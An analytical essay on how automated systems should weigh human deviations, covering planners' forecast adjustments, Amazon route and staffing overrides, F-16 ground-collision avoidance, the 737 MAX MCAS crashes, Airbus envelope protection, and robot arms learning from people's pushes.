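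Optimism is one explanation, since people who plan a promotion tend to expect too much from it. But the retailer's staff also often confused a forecast with a decision about how much to stock. Suppose a missed sale costs $3 and an unsold item costs $1. The shop should stock enough to meet demand three times out of four, which usually means more than it expects to sell. Someone who expects to sell 100 and enters 130 has made a poor forecast but perhaps a sensible stock decision. But stock systems are designed for unbiased forecasts and typically add their own safety margin, so the company ends up stocking two margins.

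Consistent adjustments don't necessarily reflect expertise. The retailer's staff raised the sales forecasts too much week after week, partly because they were pursuing a different goal from the one the software assumed. An analyst who treated the pattern as market knowledge would have taught the software to overestimate sales. It is better to record the forecast and the stock decision separately, as Fildes and colleagues recommend.

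Some of the other adjustments may have corrected for bad software rather than drawn on private information about the market, much as the child-welfare screeners ignored incorrect scores. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales gave a more accurate forecast than the software did. If the planners were reacting to the software's faults, the company should fix the software before it judges the planners.

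The researchers used later forecasts to test several ways of treating the adjustments. The table shows average percentage errors, excluding the most extreme cases.

| Forecasts that planners had | Software alone | Planners' version | All changes halved | Smallest half of changes cancelled | Changes reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised, manufacturers | 32.3% | 42.5% | 38.1% | 45.1% | 32.9% |
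| Lowered, manufacturers | 52.6% | 29.8% | 49.3% | 36.0% | 28.6% |
| Raised, retailer | 30.3% | 47.7% | 38.5% | 47.3% | 27.4% |
| Lowered, retailer | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.8% | 27.0% | 18.9% |

Banning small adjustments to forecasts didn't work, even though many of them were in the wrong direction. Among the increases, large ones did the most damage, and many of the small decreases were in the right direction but should have been larger. Halving every adjustment improved the forecasts that planners had raised but worsened those they had lowered.

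Reweighting did best overall. It uses the planner's change as evidence and learns from past results how much weight it deserves:

new forecast = λ₁ × software's forecast + λ₂ × planner's change

The researchers estimated two weights, λ₁ for the software's forecast and λ₂ for the planner's adjustment, separately for increases and decreases at each company. If λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.3 for increases, a planner who adds 50 units raises the forecast by 15. Some of the improvement may not come from the planners' knowledge, because λ₁ also corrects any general tendency of the software to forecast too high or too low.

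Fildes and colleagues warn that planners might respond to such a correction by putting in less effort, or by exaggerating their changes to cancel out the reduction, which would make the old weights wrong. They prefer other measures, including better feedback and a standard list of reasons for each change. The companies' software gave planners no reliable measure of whether their changes had helped, and planners who looked back at their own notes couldn't explain past changes. At the manufacturers, 33% of the changes that followed one in the wrong direction were also in the wrong direction, about the same as the overall rate of 32%.

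### Drivers whose routes are not the shortest

A delivery driver knows things about a neighbourhood that a route planner may leave out, such as when traffic builds up or when customers are likely to be home. In March 2021, Amazon (2021) invited researchers to learn from this tacit knowledge in its Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, supported by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The organisers told entrants that length, duration and cost don't fully define how good a real route is.

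*2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest whose entrants received data on 6,112 routes that Amazon drivers completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018, with an average of 148 stops each. The data included the order of the stops, estimated travel times, package sizes and any delivery times customers requested. Amazon rated each route high, medium or low in quality after analysing delivery defects and other measures of driver experience, customer satisfaction and productivity. Entrants then had to predict the order of stops on another 3,072 routes, all rated high. Amazon received 45 final submissions.

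The winning team found patterns in the historical routes and added them as constraints to a conventional route-planning program. The program penalizes routes that break these patterns. Another team adjusted the travel times between stops according to the planning zone that Amazon assigns to each stop.

A program can reproduce a driver's choice by adding a penalty for each crossing between zones, even if nobody has worked out why the driver finishes one zone before starting the next. Suppose the fastest route takes 60 minutes and crosses between two zones three times, while the driver's route takes 62 minutes and crosses once. With a penalty of 5 minutes per crossing, the first route totals 75 minutes and the second 67, so the program selects the driver's route.

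The reason for a driver's departure from the plan still matters if conditions change. A driver may finish one zone first because parking is difficult, or because the warehouse loaded the van in that order. Amazon also devised the zones, so a program that learns to follow them may be learning Amazon's habits as well as the drivers' knowledge. If the warehouse changed how it loads vans, a penalty learned from the old routes could make the new ones worse.

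The contest also scored programs on how closely they matched the order of stops on a high-quality route, so a program that found an even better order would have lost marks. The quality ratings did keep entrants from copying every driver indiscriminately. But the data contain only the route each driver took, not the plan the driver was given, and nobody drove the alternatives. The data can therefore show what good routes have in common, but not how much a driver gained by a particular departure from the plan.

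### Habit, workload and pressure

People can also deviate predictably for reasons unrelated to the right answer. IESE Business School describes a study of seven sales campaigns at the fashion retailer Zara, where managers could override software that recommended prices. Most were more likely to do so when they had too many recommendations to check. The context that influenced these overrides was the managers' own workload, which is not evidence of what a coat should cost. When Zara gave managers clearer feedback on their revenue, those who had overridden the software most began to follow it more, which suggests that many of their overrides came from habit rather than knowledge.

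Overrides that hurt results on average can still help in some cases. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, merchants who could overrule the software's decisions reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. A young product has a short sales history, so the software has little to learn from and a merchant's outside knowledge is more useful. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports a similar pattern at a large retailer, where managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the software when historical data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Their discretion could do harm, however, when they faced pressure from stakeholders or had misaligned incentives.

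A company can often find out what would have happened without an override, which bail researchers couldn't do for jailed defendants. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues did this in an experiment covering 32,000 products in 12 countries. They used a predictive measure to identify price changes by staff that were likely to perform poorly, then blocked those changes for a treatment group of products and allowed them for the rest. Blocking them improved results on average. The researchers excluded more promising changes to limit the business risk, so the experiment supports blocking overrides that are predictably bad but provides little evidence about the others.

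The same method could help with a dispute at Amazon's warehouses. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don't like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a newsletter item that relays other reporting, managers have been bypassing staffing software and Amazon plans to enforce its use more strictly. Some managers say the software recommends staffing cuts after a brief slowdown in packages. They may be right, but spare workers also make a manager's shift easier, so the complaints are weak evidence. Before banning overrides, Amazon could test whether they help by allowing them on randomly chosen shifts and comparing labour costs and late packages with those on other shifts.

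## Aircraft that overrule their pilots

In this section, a deviation is a control input, or a failure to make one, that differs from what the aircraft's software calculates to be safe. A pilot diving towards a hillside may have two seconds left, which is too little time to read and answer a question, so the software can only let the pilot's action stand or replace it.

### The F-16's last-moment recovery

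Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixed on a target or unconscious after a hard turn. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, which killed 24 people.

Warnings alone had not solved the problem. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) point out in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warning systems are prone to false alarms and are useless to a pilot who has passed out. A conscious pilot can also misread the warning or fly the wrong escape maneuver.

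The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control instead. It works as follows:

1. The software continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the ground, which it draws from elevation data stored on board.
2. As the danger grows, two arrow-shaped marks on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other.
3. When the predicted path touches the ground profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
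4. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

The pilot can end the recovery at any time and can switch the system off before or during a flight. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled his F-16 level and began to pull up. He regained consciousness in time to pull harder himself.

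### Why acting late is a test of the pilot

The designers ranked three principles for the collision-avoidance system in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Putting collisions last makes sense because F-16 pilots fly low and dive at targets as part of their work, and they would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

To find out how late the system should act, test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. According to Lyons and colleagues, the engineers measured this limit in time before impact, whereas earlier projects had used height above the ground. The tests produced a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when an automatic recovery stops feeling premature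 and the last moment when the aircraft's hardest recovery would clear the ground.

The system acts within that interval, when a competent pilot who had seen the ground would already have pulled up. Because it waits that long, the pilot's inaction is stronger evidence that something is wrong. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 dives, 9,990 are by alert pilots and 10 are by pilots who are unconscious or disoriented and will not recover unaided.

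| Time left to start a recovery | Alert pilots still diving | Pilots in trouble still diving | Chance that a pilot still diving is in trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9,990 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 4 seconds | 2,000 | 10 | 0.5% |
| 2 seconds | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| Almost none | 1 | 10 | 91% |

A system that took over at four seconds would interrupt 200 alert pilots for every one it saved, while a system that took over at the last moment would interrupt one alert pilot for every ten it saved. The later takeover requires no information about the pilot's state of mind, only the fact that the pilot has not acted.

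The system can wait this long because it pulls up hard. By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 450 miles an hour loses about 440 feet while levelling out at 5 g, but about 1,700 feet at 2 g, so the harder recovery can start nearly four seconds later. This is a problem for light aircraft, because their certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports early flight tests suggesting that such an aircraft can still avoid most nuisance recoveries if the software can choose among several escape paths.

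The test also depends on pilots flying as they did before the system existed. Lyons and colleagues worry that some will trust the system too much and fly more aggressively, perhaps using the converging marks to judge how low they can go. Alert pilots would then still be diving at the last moment, so a late dive would be weaker evidence of trouble.

### Saves and false activations

The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. Published totals differ, partly because the pages that give them are undated. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, while Lockheed Martin lists 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s, which would bring the total to at least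 16 pilots. The true figure may now be higher.

Counting an incident as a save means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgment is most certain when the pilot was unconscious, as in two cases over Nevada, about six months apart, that Popular Science describes. It is slightly less certain when the pilot was disoriented, but the system triggers so late that the pilot would have had very little time to recover alone. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes is an estimate of the design's capability, not a count of actual saves.

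No total of false activations has been published alongside the counts of saves, so nobody outside the programme can work out what share of recoveries were necessary. Some were presumably unnecessary. LeClair and colleagues, whose team included testers of the system on the F-16 and F-35, write that military versions must have low nuisance rates but that some nuisance is expected because of technical limits and the demands of combat. Air Force Reserve Command reports that testers also check fixes for problems found in the field.

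LeClair and colleagues distinguish nuisance activations from unsafe ones. A nuisance recovery comes too early or without need, but does no damage if the pilot waits for it to finish. An unsafe activation creates a danger that the pilot must act to escape. They accept that no system can eliminate unsafe activations, so they require that the pilot be able to disconnect the system immediately. They would also send the system's commands through an ordinary autopilot that permits only normal rates of movement. A fault in the collision software could still produce a wrong command, but the autopilot would prevent it from throwing the control surfaces to their limits.

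### One faulty sensor on Lion Air 610

The Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly activated when it was unsafe to do so. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added MCAS, which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps up. Boeing added it partly to make the MAX handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots would need no simulator training to switch.

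MCAS took its angle of attack from one sensor at a time. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how Lion Air 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with MCAS using the left sensor, which read about 21 degrees higher than the right one. A stall warning shook the captain's control column from the moment the nose lifted, although the instruments showed a fairly level aircraft at a fairly high speed. Those instrument readings were evidence that the sensor was wrong, but MCAS did not use them. Its model was misspecified because it did not include a faulty sensor as a possible cause of a high reading.

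In just over five minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times. Each time, the crew used the electric trim switches to tilt the stabiliser back, and the captain's inputs kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. But none of these inputs changed the system's estimate of the angle of attack, and each use of the switches reset MCAS so that it could act again five seconds later.

He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer had been busy with a checklist for unreliable airspeed, and his corrections were too short. In the flight recorder's data for the last minute, a lower trim reading means a stronger push downwards.

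| Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Lowest trim reading | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | not reported |
| 3 seconds | 5 seconds in total | 2.9 units | 65 lb |
| 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 82 lb |
| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 93 lb |

US certification guidance treats 75 lb as the most a pilot should have to pull for a short time with both hands. The aircraft hit the sea, and all 189 people on board died.

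Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within three seconds and trim it out. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to cancel each one. In the simulator, Boeing tested an unwanted movement of 0.6 degrees, the limit at high speed, but not the 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command at low speed. It also didn't simulate the false sensor reading that would set off the real activations. KNKT judged the design and certification inadequate.

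The night before, a different crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand it, then stopped MCAS with two switches that cut power to the stabiliser trim, and landed safely. Their override was skilled and revealed what was wrong. But their report left out the stall warning and their use of the cutout switches. Boeing's manuals didn't mention MCAS either, so the next crew had no description of the system or of how the previous crew had stopped it.

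### Ethiopian 302 and the limits of an off switch

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing reminded pilots of the cutout switches in a bulletin. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines 302 failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* recounts that the false reading triggered four nose-down activations while the engines stayed at take-off thrust. The crew found the activations increasingly difficult, and eventually impossible, to counter. All 157 people on board died.

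This crew did use the cutout switches. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer then tried to move the stabiliser with the manual wheel and said it was not working. The air load on the tail grows with speed, and the aircraft was flying very fast. The recorder later shows brief electric trim inputs, which could only have worked with the power restored, and then the final MCAS activation. An override is of little use if a person can't carry it out in the conditions that call for it.

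Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the crew. Ethiopia's final report, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, named repeated, uncommanded MCAS inputs triggered by a false sensor reading as the probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accepted that MCAS contributed but, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, thought that poor crew management and the airline's lack of preparation did too. France's investigation agency, BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian findings on MCAS but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance, especially before MCAS first activated.

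Both views can be right. The crew left the thrust high, which made the wheel harder to turn, but Boeing had designed a system whose safety depended on crews responding quickly and correctly while facing several false warnings at once. It is reasonable to expect some crews to fail at that.

The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesigned MCAS in November 2020. The new version compares both sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once for each high reading, whereas the old version could act repeatedly, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column.

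### Two wrong sensors that outvoted a right one

A second sensor helps only if it doesn't fail in the same way as the first. Airbus airliners have three angle-of-attack sensors. They also have flight-envelope protection, which means the flight computers normally block any sidestick command that would take the aircraft outside safe limits. For example, if the angle of attack comes too close to a stall, the computers lower the nose even if the pilot is pulling back.

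On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321 flying as Lufthansa 1829 from Bilbao to Munich was climbing through about 31,000 feet when it pitched down. It descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute before the crew levelled it at 27,000 feet, and they then had to hold the sidestick well back to keep it level. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, found that two of the three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at almost the same angle. The computers treated the two matching readings as correct and rejected those from the third sensor, which was working.

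The frozen reading was harmless at lower altitudes. But the protection activates at a smaller angle as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, and during the climb this threshold fell to the false reading. The crew exchanged messages with the airline's maintenance staff and switched off one of the air-data units. The flight computers then changed to a mode without this protection, and the aircraft landed normally in Munich. In December 2014, Europe's aviation regulator warned that in the worst case even a fully pulled sidestick might not stop such a descent. It told crews to switch off two of the three air-data units if this happened.

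A shared cause can greatly increase the risk that sensors fail together. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in 100 million. If ice also disables two together on one flight in a million, the risk is more than 30 times as high. A designer who wants independence needs a different kind of evidence, such as an estimate of the angle of attack from speed, weight and pitch.

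### US Airways 1549

The same protection looks better in the case of US Airways 1549. On 15 January 2009, the Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese after leaving New York's LaGuardia airport and lost almost all thrust in both engines. Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people on board survived.

Within seconds of the bird strike, he started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine in the tail that generates electricity. The checklist for losing both engines put this step later. It was written for a failure at cruising altitude, where a crew has time to work through several pages, and the two pilots never reached the end. A system that enforced the checklist's order would have counted the early start as an error.

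The NTSB concluded in its 2010 report that Sullenberger's decision to start the auxiliary power unit improved the outcome. The unit supplied the electrical power that kept the flight computers in their normal mode, which protects against a stall. This makes the decision a skilled deviation in the strict sense. Anyone could also have checked his reason, which was that an aircraft without engines will soon need another source of power.

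The protection he had preserved then limited his control over the landing. In the last 50 feet he pulled the sidestick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the impact. The NTSB found that the software reduced the effect of his inputs, so the nose did not rise as far as the normal limit allowed. The aircraft hit the water descending at about 12.5 feet per second, compared with the 3.5 Airbus had assumed when certifying it for water landings, and the impact tore open the rear fuselage.

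However, the NTSB did not blame the software for the hard landing. It attributed the difficulty in raising the nose to the low airspeed on the final approach, which had already used up most of the available angle of attack. It also credited the protection with letting him pull fully back without the risk of a stall. The protection's last few degrees of caution may have added to the damage by keeping the nose slightly lower, but a stall a few seconds earlier could have killed people, so the protection seems to have been worth having on that flight.

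Boeing's 777 handles the same trade-off differently. Its protections resist the pilot, but the pilot can exceed the limit by pulling harder. The extra force is a rough sign of conviction, like the size of a planner's change to a sales forecast, but it is less reliable because a frightened pilot also pulls hard.

### When pilots keep pushing back

A pilot's opposition should carry different weight depending on why the system intervened. Auto GCAS takes over on the assumption that the pilot is unconscious or has lost track of the ground. A pilot who deliberately cancels the recovery is conscious, so the override removes much of the reason to continue. MCAS acted on a sensor reading, and a pilot's resistance doesn't directly show whether that reading is wrong. It is still evidence of an error, because crews resist false activations more often than correct ones.

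Suppose 10% of activations are false. Crews oppose 90% of the false ones and, because they are startled or confused, 20% of the correct ones. Each act of opposition then multiplies the odds of a fault by 4.5:

odds after n acts of opposition = (0.1/0.9) × 4.5ⁿ

The chance of a fault rises from 10% to 33% after one act of opposition, 69% after two and 91% after three. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the case because they treat each act as independent. A pilot who has misunderstood the situation will probably make the same mistake again. But the Lion Air crew opposed MCAS 21 times in five minutes, and the software's response did not change with repeated opposition.

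A pilot's persistence alone can't determine whether software should yield. French investigators found that a pilot of Air France 447 kept pulling the nose up during much of its fall in 2009, although the aircraft really had stalled. Software that yielded to any sustained input would have yielded to him. The other evidence distinguishes the two flights. On Lion Air 610, the second sensor disagreed with the first, and the speed and pitch did not fit a stall. Air France 447 was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up, which closely fits a stall.

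When pilots repeatedly oppose a system's command, the system should therefore stop repeating it and check the reading behind it against sources that could not share the same fault. If those sources disagree with the reading, the system should withdraw and tell the crew which reading may be wrong. The MAX could not give Lion Air's pilots this warning, because its alert for a disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors worked only on aircraft fitted with an optional indicator, which theirs did not have.

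Acting late makes all this easier, because a system that waits has more evidence and gives the pilot fewer reasons to resist. MCAS acted without waiting for any sign that the crew had failed to respond. It pushed the nose down while the pilots were already flying by hand, and at low altitude an error left them far less time to recover than the Lufthansa crew had at 31,000 feet.

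## Robots that learn from a person's push

Some robot arms, unlike MCAS, revise their planned path when a person pushes them off it. In this section, "deviation" means such a push.

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee over a kitchen table when a woman pushes the arm. She may have bumped it by accident. She may have wanted the cup lower and pushed clumsily. Or she may want the cup kept away from her body, a goal that the robot's software can't represent. The joint sensors could register much the same force in all three cases, but the robot should ignore the bump, learn from the clumsy push, and somehow find out the reason for the third.

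### A model of people who choose imperfectly

To learn from a push, the robot needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want. The usual one is the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward of the action)

Here β ≥ 0 measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If two actions have rewards of 2 and 0, the chance of choosing the worse one is 1/(1 + exp(2β)), which is 12% at β = 1 and 0.25% at β = 3. At β = 0 the person chooses at random.

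The same number determines how much the robot learns about a person's goal from their choice. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to two goals. Under the first goal, action A is better than action B by 2, and under the second it is worse by 2. The person picks A.

| β | Chance that the person picks the worse action | Robot's belief in the first goal after seeing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
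| 1 | 12% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 99.75% |

Robotics researchers typically fixed β in advance. A robot with a fixed, positive β treats every push as a fairly reliable sign of some goal it already represents, so it misinterprets the push when the person has a goal it doesn't represent.

### Measuring how well a known goal explains a push

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe the trouble and a partial remedy. Their robot plans the path with the lowest cost, which is a weighted sum of features such as the cup's height above the table. When somebody pushes the arm, the software bends the planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path the person wants. In the simplest method, it then changes the weights:

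new weights = old weights − α × (features of the pushed path − features of the planned path)

The constant α sets how fast the robot learns. If a push lowers the sum of the heights along the planned path from 30 to 24 and α is 0.1, the weight on height rises by 0.1 × 6, or 0.6. The robot will then carry cups lower.

Now suppose the woman pushes the arm away from her body and happens to lower it a little. The robot has no feature for distance from people, so it learns to carry cups closer to the table, which she never asked for. Tracking several candidate goals doesn't prevent this, because the software works out which one best fits her push but never checks whether any fits well.

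The remedy is to estimate β afresh for each push, by comparing the push with the smallest one that would have changed the features by the same amount:

β = k / [2 × (size of the actual push² − size of the smallest push²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints. Suppose a downward push of 5 units would have been enough to lower the cup as far as it went down. The squared size of that push is 25. If the woman pushed down with 5 units and sideways with 1, the squared size of her push is 26, and β is 3.5. If she pushed down with 5 and sideways with 12, it is 169, and β is about 0.02. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would hardly have pushed sideways so hard, so she probably wanted something else.

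The software uses earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew to convert β into a probability that a known goal explains the push. It then multiplies the change in the weights by roughly that probability. If the probability is 10%, the weight on height would rise by 0.06 instead of 0.6.

### Results with twelve people

To collect those earlier pushes, the researchers had 12 people each correct a moving arm in a specified way, such as by changing its distance from the table or the angle of the cup. They then calculated β with different sets of features in the software, so that the features could account for the same push in one calculation but not in another. On average, β was significantly higher when the software included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017).

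The main study tested learning during the task, with 12 people who had never used the robot. They corrected an arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The software had a feature for the problem in half of the tasks. Each person worked with both a robot that learned fully from every push and one that estimated β.

| | Software has the feature | Software lacks the feature |
|---|---|---|
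| Gap between the robot's path and the right one | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Significantly smaller with estimated β (p = 0.001) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning by the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate it significantly higher for completing the task or for understanding what they wanted. That makes sense, because the method only keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing and doesn't help it work out what the person meant.

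The study gives good evidence for this limited benefit in one setting. The researchers told participants what to correct and showed them the right path, so nobody pushed for a reason of their own. Ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds. With so few people, the lack of a significant difference on the other tasks doesn't prove that estimating β does no harm there.

Reducing what the robot learns from a push can still cause problems for the person. If the robot doesn't update, its arm returns to its original path after the push and carries the coffee close to the woman's body again. By ignoring her push, the robot overrules her, and she has to push again.

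### Why a low β does not mean an error

A low β shows only that the person's action fits none of the robot's goals well. An accidental bump would produce a low β, and so would a push made for a good reason that the designers left out. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), from the same group, reports the user study again and adds a test that shows how confusing the signal can be. In that test, twelve people guided a robot arm by hand through a whole task. The software could represent three goals: moving efficiently, staying near the table and avoiding a laptop.

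| What people tried to do | Could the software represent it? | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right goal with a high β from 10 of the 12 people |
| Keep the cup away from their bodies | No | No clear goal, and a low β |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some people, the laptop goal with a high β |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear goal from a single demonstration, but the right one from all 12 together |

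The third row shows that a high β can be wrong too. Some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, so the software found a goal that fit the action well, even though the action had a different purpose. This error is more likely with a larger set of possible goals, since one of them will usually fit a single action.

In the fourth row, people did what the researchers asked but lowered the cup gradually. The software added up the cup's height at every point, so the best path under its formula dropped straight to the table and stayed there. A smooth, natural movement therefore looked like a poor attempt. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell whether the robot lacks the person's goal or has the wrong model of how people act.

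More examples can help. Pooling all 12 demonstrations made the table goal clear, but it lowered the robot's confidence still further when people were protecting their bodies. Random clumsiness tends to average out, whereas a reason missing from the robot's model keeps shifting the pushes in the same direction, as with the store managers' early orders. A robot that has had only one push may also have to act before it can collect 11 more.

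Bobu and colleagues suggest different ways for a robot to respond to a low β. A robot that shares a task with a person could stop and ask for clarification. One that only needs occasional correction could discard the push and carry on. A robot could also make smaller changes, as in the user study. The cost rule favours asking when the person could plausibly have either bumped the robot or had a good reason to push it, and can answer easily. Discarding the push is risky when the robot is carrying hot coffee past somebody.

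### Asking the person to teach the missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020; published at a conference in 2021), the robot asks for "feature traces" when β falls below a threshold. These are movements that show the robot what it is missing. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the robot's arm above the laptop and guides it outwards until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions.

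The software assumes that the feature is strongest at the start of each trace and weakens along the way, so every pair of positions on a trace gives a comparison. A neural network learns to reproduce the order. A trace with 21 positions gives 210 comparisons, so ten traces give 2,100. The comparisons also use the noisy-choice model, which allows for a few movements in the wrong direction. Once the robot has the new feature, it returns to the push it couldn't explain and learns from it.

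Bobu and colleagues report that this method took much less human input than learning from full demonstrations and produced goals that carried over better to new situations. They tested it on a physical arm with an expert teacher and in simulation with other users. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that learn before they start work. The person teaches the robot each feature separately, then how to combine them.

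A trace can also capture tacit knowledge, since someone who can't say why the cup's path feels wrong may still be able to move the arm from a bad position to a good one.

But the method assumes that the person had a reason for the push. The published procedure goes straight from a low β to a request for traces, without letting the person say that they bumped the arm by accident. The robot would then ask them to teach a feature that doesn't exist. Asking a quick yes-or-no question first would avoid most of these mistaken requests.

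### Robots that say what they are unsure about

Recent work tries to make the questions more precise. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study demonstrations rather than pushes and give each feature its own β:

P(path) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

For each feature, φ is its value along the path, θ is how much the person cares about it, and β is how consistently the demonstrations reflect that. Only the product of β and θ affects behaviour. If someone's paths pass the laptop at widely varying distances, she may not care about the laptop (θ near zero) or she may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright (β near zero), and the demonstrations would look the same in both cases.

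Merker and colleagues cite two methods from 2025 for handling imperfect teaching. Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate how expert each demonstrator is, and Hwang and colleagues add instructions in ordinary language. Merker and colleagues argue that such methods get more from the available data but don't identify which feature the demonstrations left unclear.

Merker's robot looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were paying attention to them. It names the feature the person most likely overlooked, for example by saying that it is unsure how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. In simulations, it generally learned the person's goals with fewer extra demonstrations than a robot that asked about features at random.

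The researchers also tested the questions on 12 people with a real robot arm. The robot asked each participant for three more demonstrations in three different ways: with no guidance, after performing the task in its current way, and by naming the unclear feature. In the first column of results, that feature received extra weight only where the robot had named it.

| Request | Change in the quality of the learned goal | Change without extra weight |
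|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | −0.018 |
| Robot performs the task first | −0.016 | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | −0.017 |

The scale runs from the worst test path to the best, so an improvement of 0.021 is about 2% of that range. Naming the feature did significantly better than the other two requests, but only with the extra weight. When the researchers applied the weight to all three requests, the differences were no longer significant.

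Most of the measured benefit therefore came from how the robot interpreted the answers. Asking helps here because a robot that has just named the laptop has good reason to interpret the next demonstration as being about the laptop. The question also changed what people did. They mostly reported concentrating on the named feature, and their demonstrations became less consistent on the others. Someone just asked about the laptop may pay less attention to keeping the coffee from spilling.

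The questions didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five participants preferred the named feature, five preferred to watch the robot first, and two preferred no guidance. The researchers had told participants about all four goals in advance, and the robot always named the right feature. The study therefore measured how people respond to correct questions and didn't test how often a robot would ask one.

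Merker and colleagues limit the number of questions the robot asks by having a language model drop features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary. This saves time, but it means the robot may never ask about an unusual concern, such as a medical device that the arm must avoid.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (October 2026) proposes that the robot identify which features the teaching left unclear, then show the person pairs of paths and ask which is better. Choosing between two paths takes less effort than guiding the arm again. This method would suit someone who can recognise a good path more easily than demonstrate one, though the robot can only offer paths that differ in ways its software already represents.

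### Why behaviour alone cannot identify errors

It might seem that a robot with enough data could separate people's goals from their mistakes without any assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases and slips. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π:

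p(R) = π

Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because one can always define a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is. This holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching for longer doesn't help.

Suppose the woman always moves the cup away from her body. Several accounts predict her behaviour equally well.

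| What she wants | How she chooses | Which of her pushes are errors |
|---|---|---|
| The cup far from her body (R) | Always picks the best action | None |
| The cup close to her body (−R) | Always picks the worst action | All |
| Nothing | Acts as she does regardless | None, since no action is better than another |
| To do exactly what she does | Always picks the best action | None |

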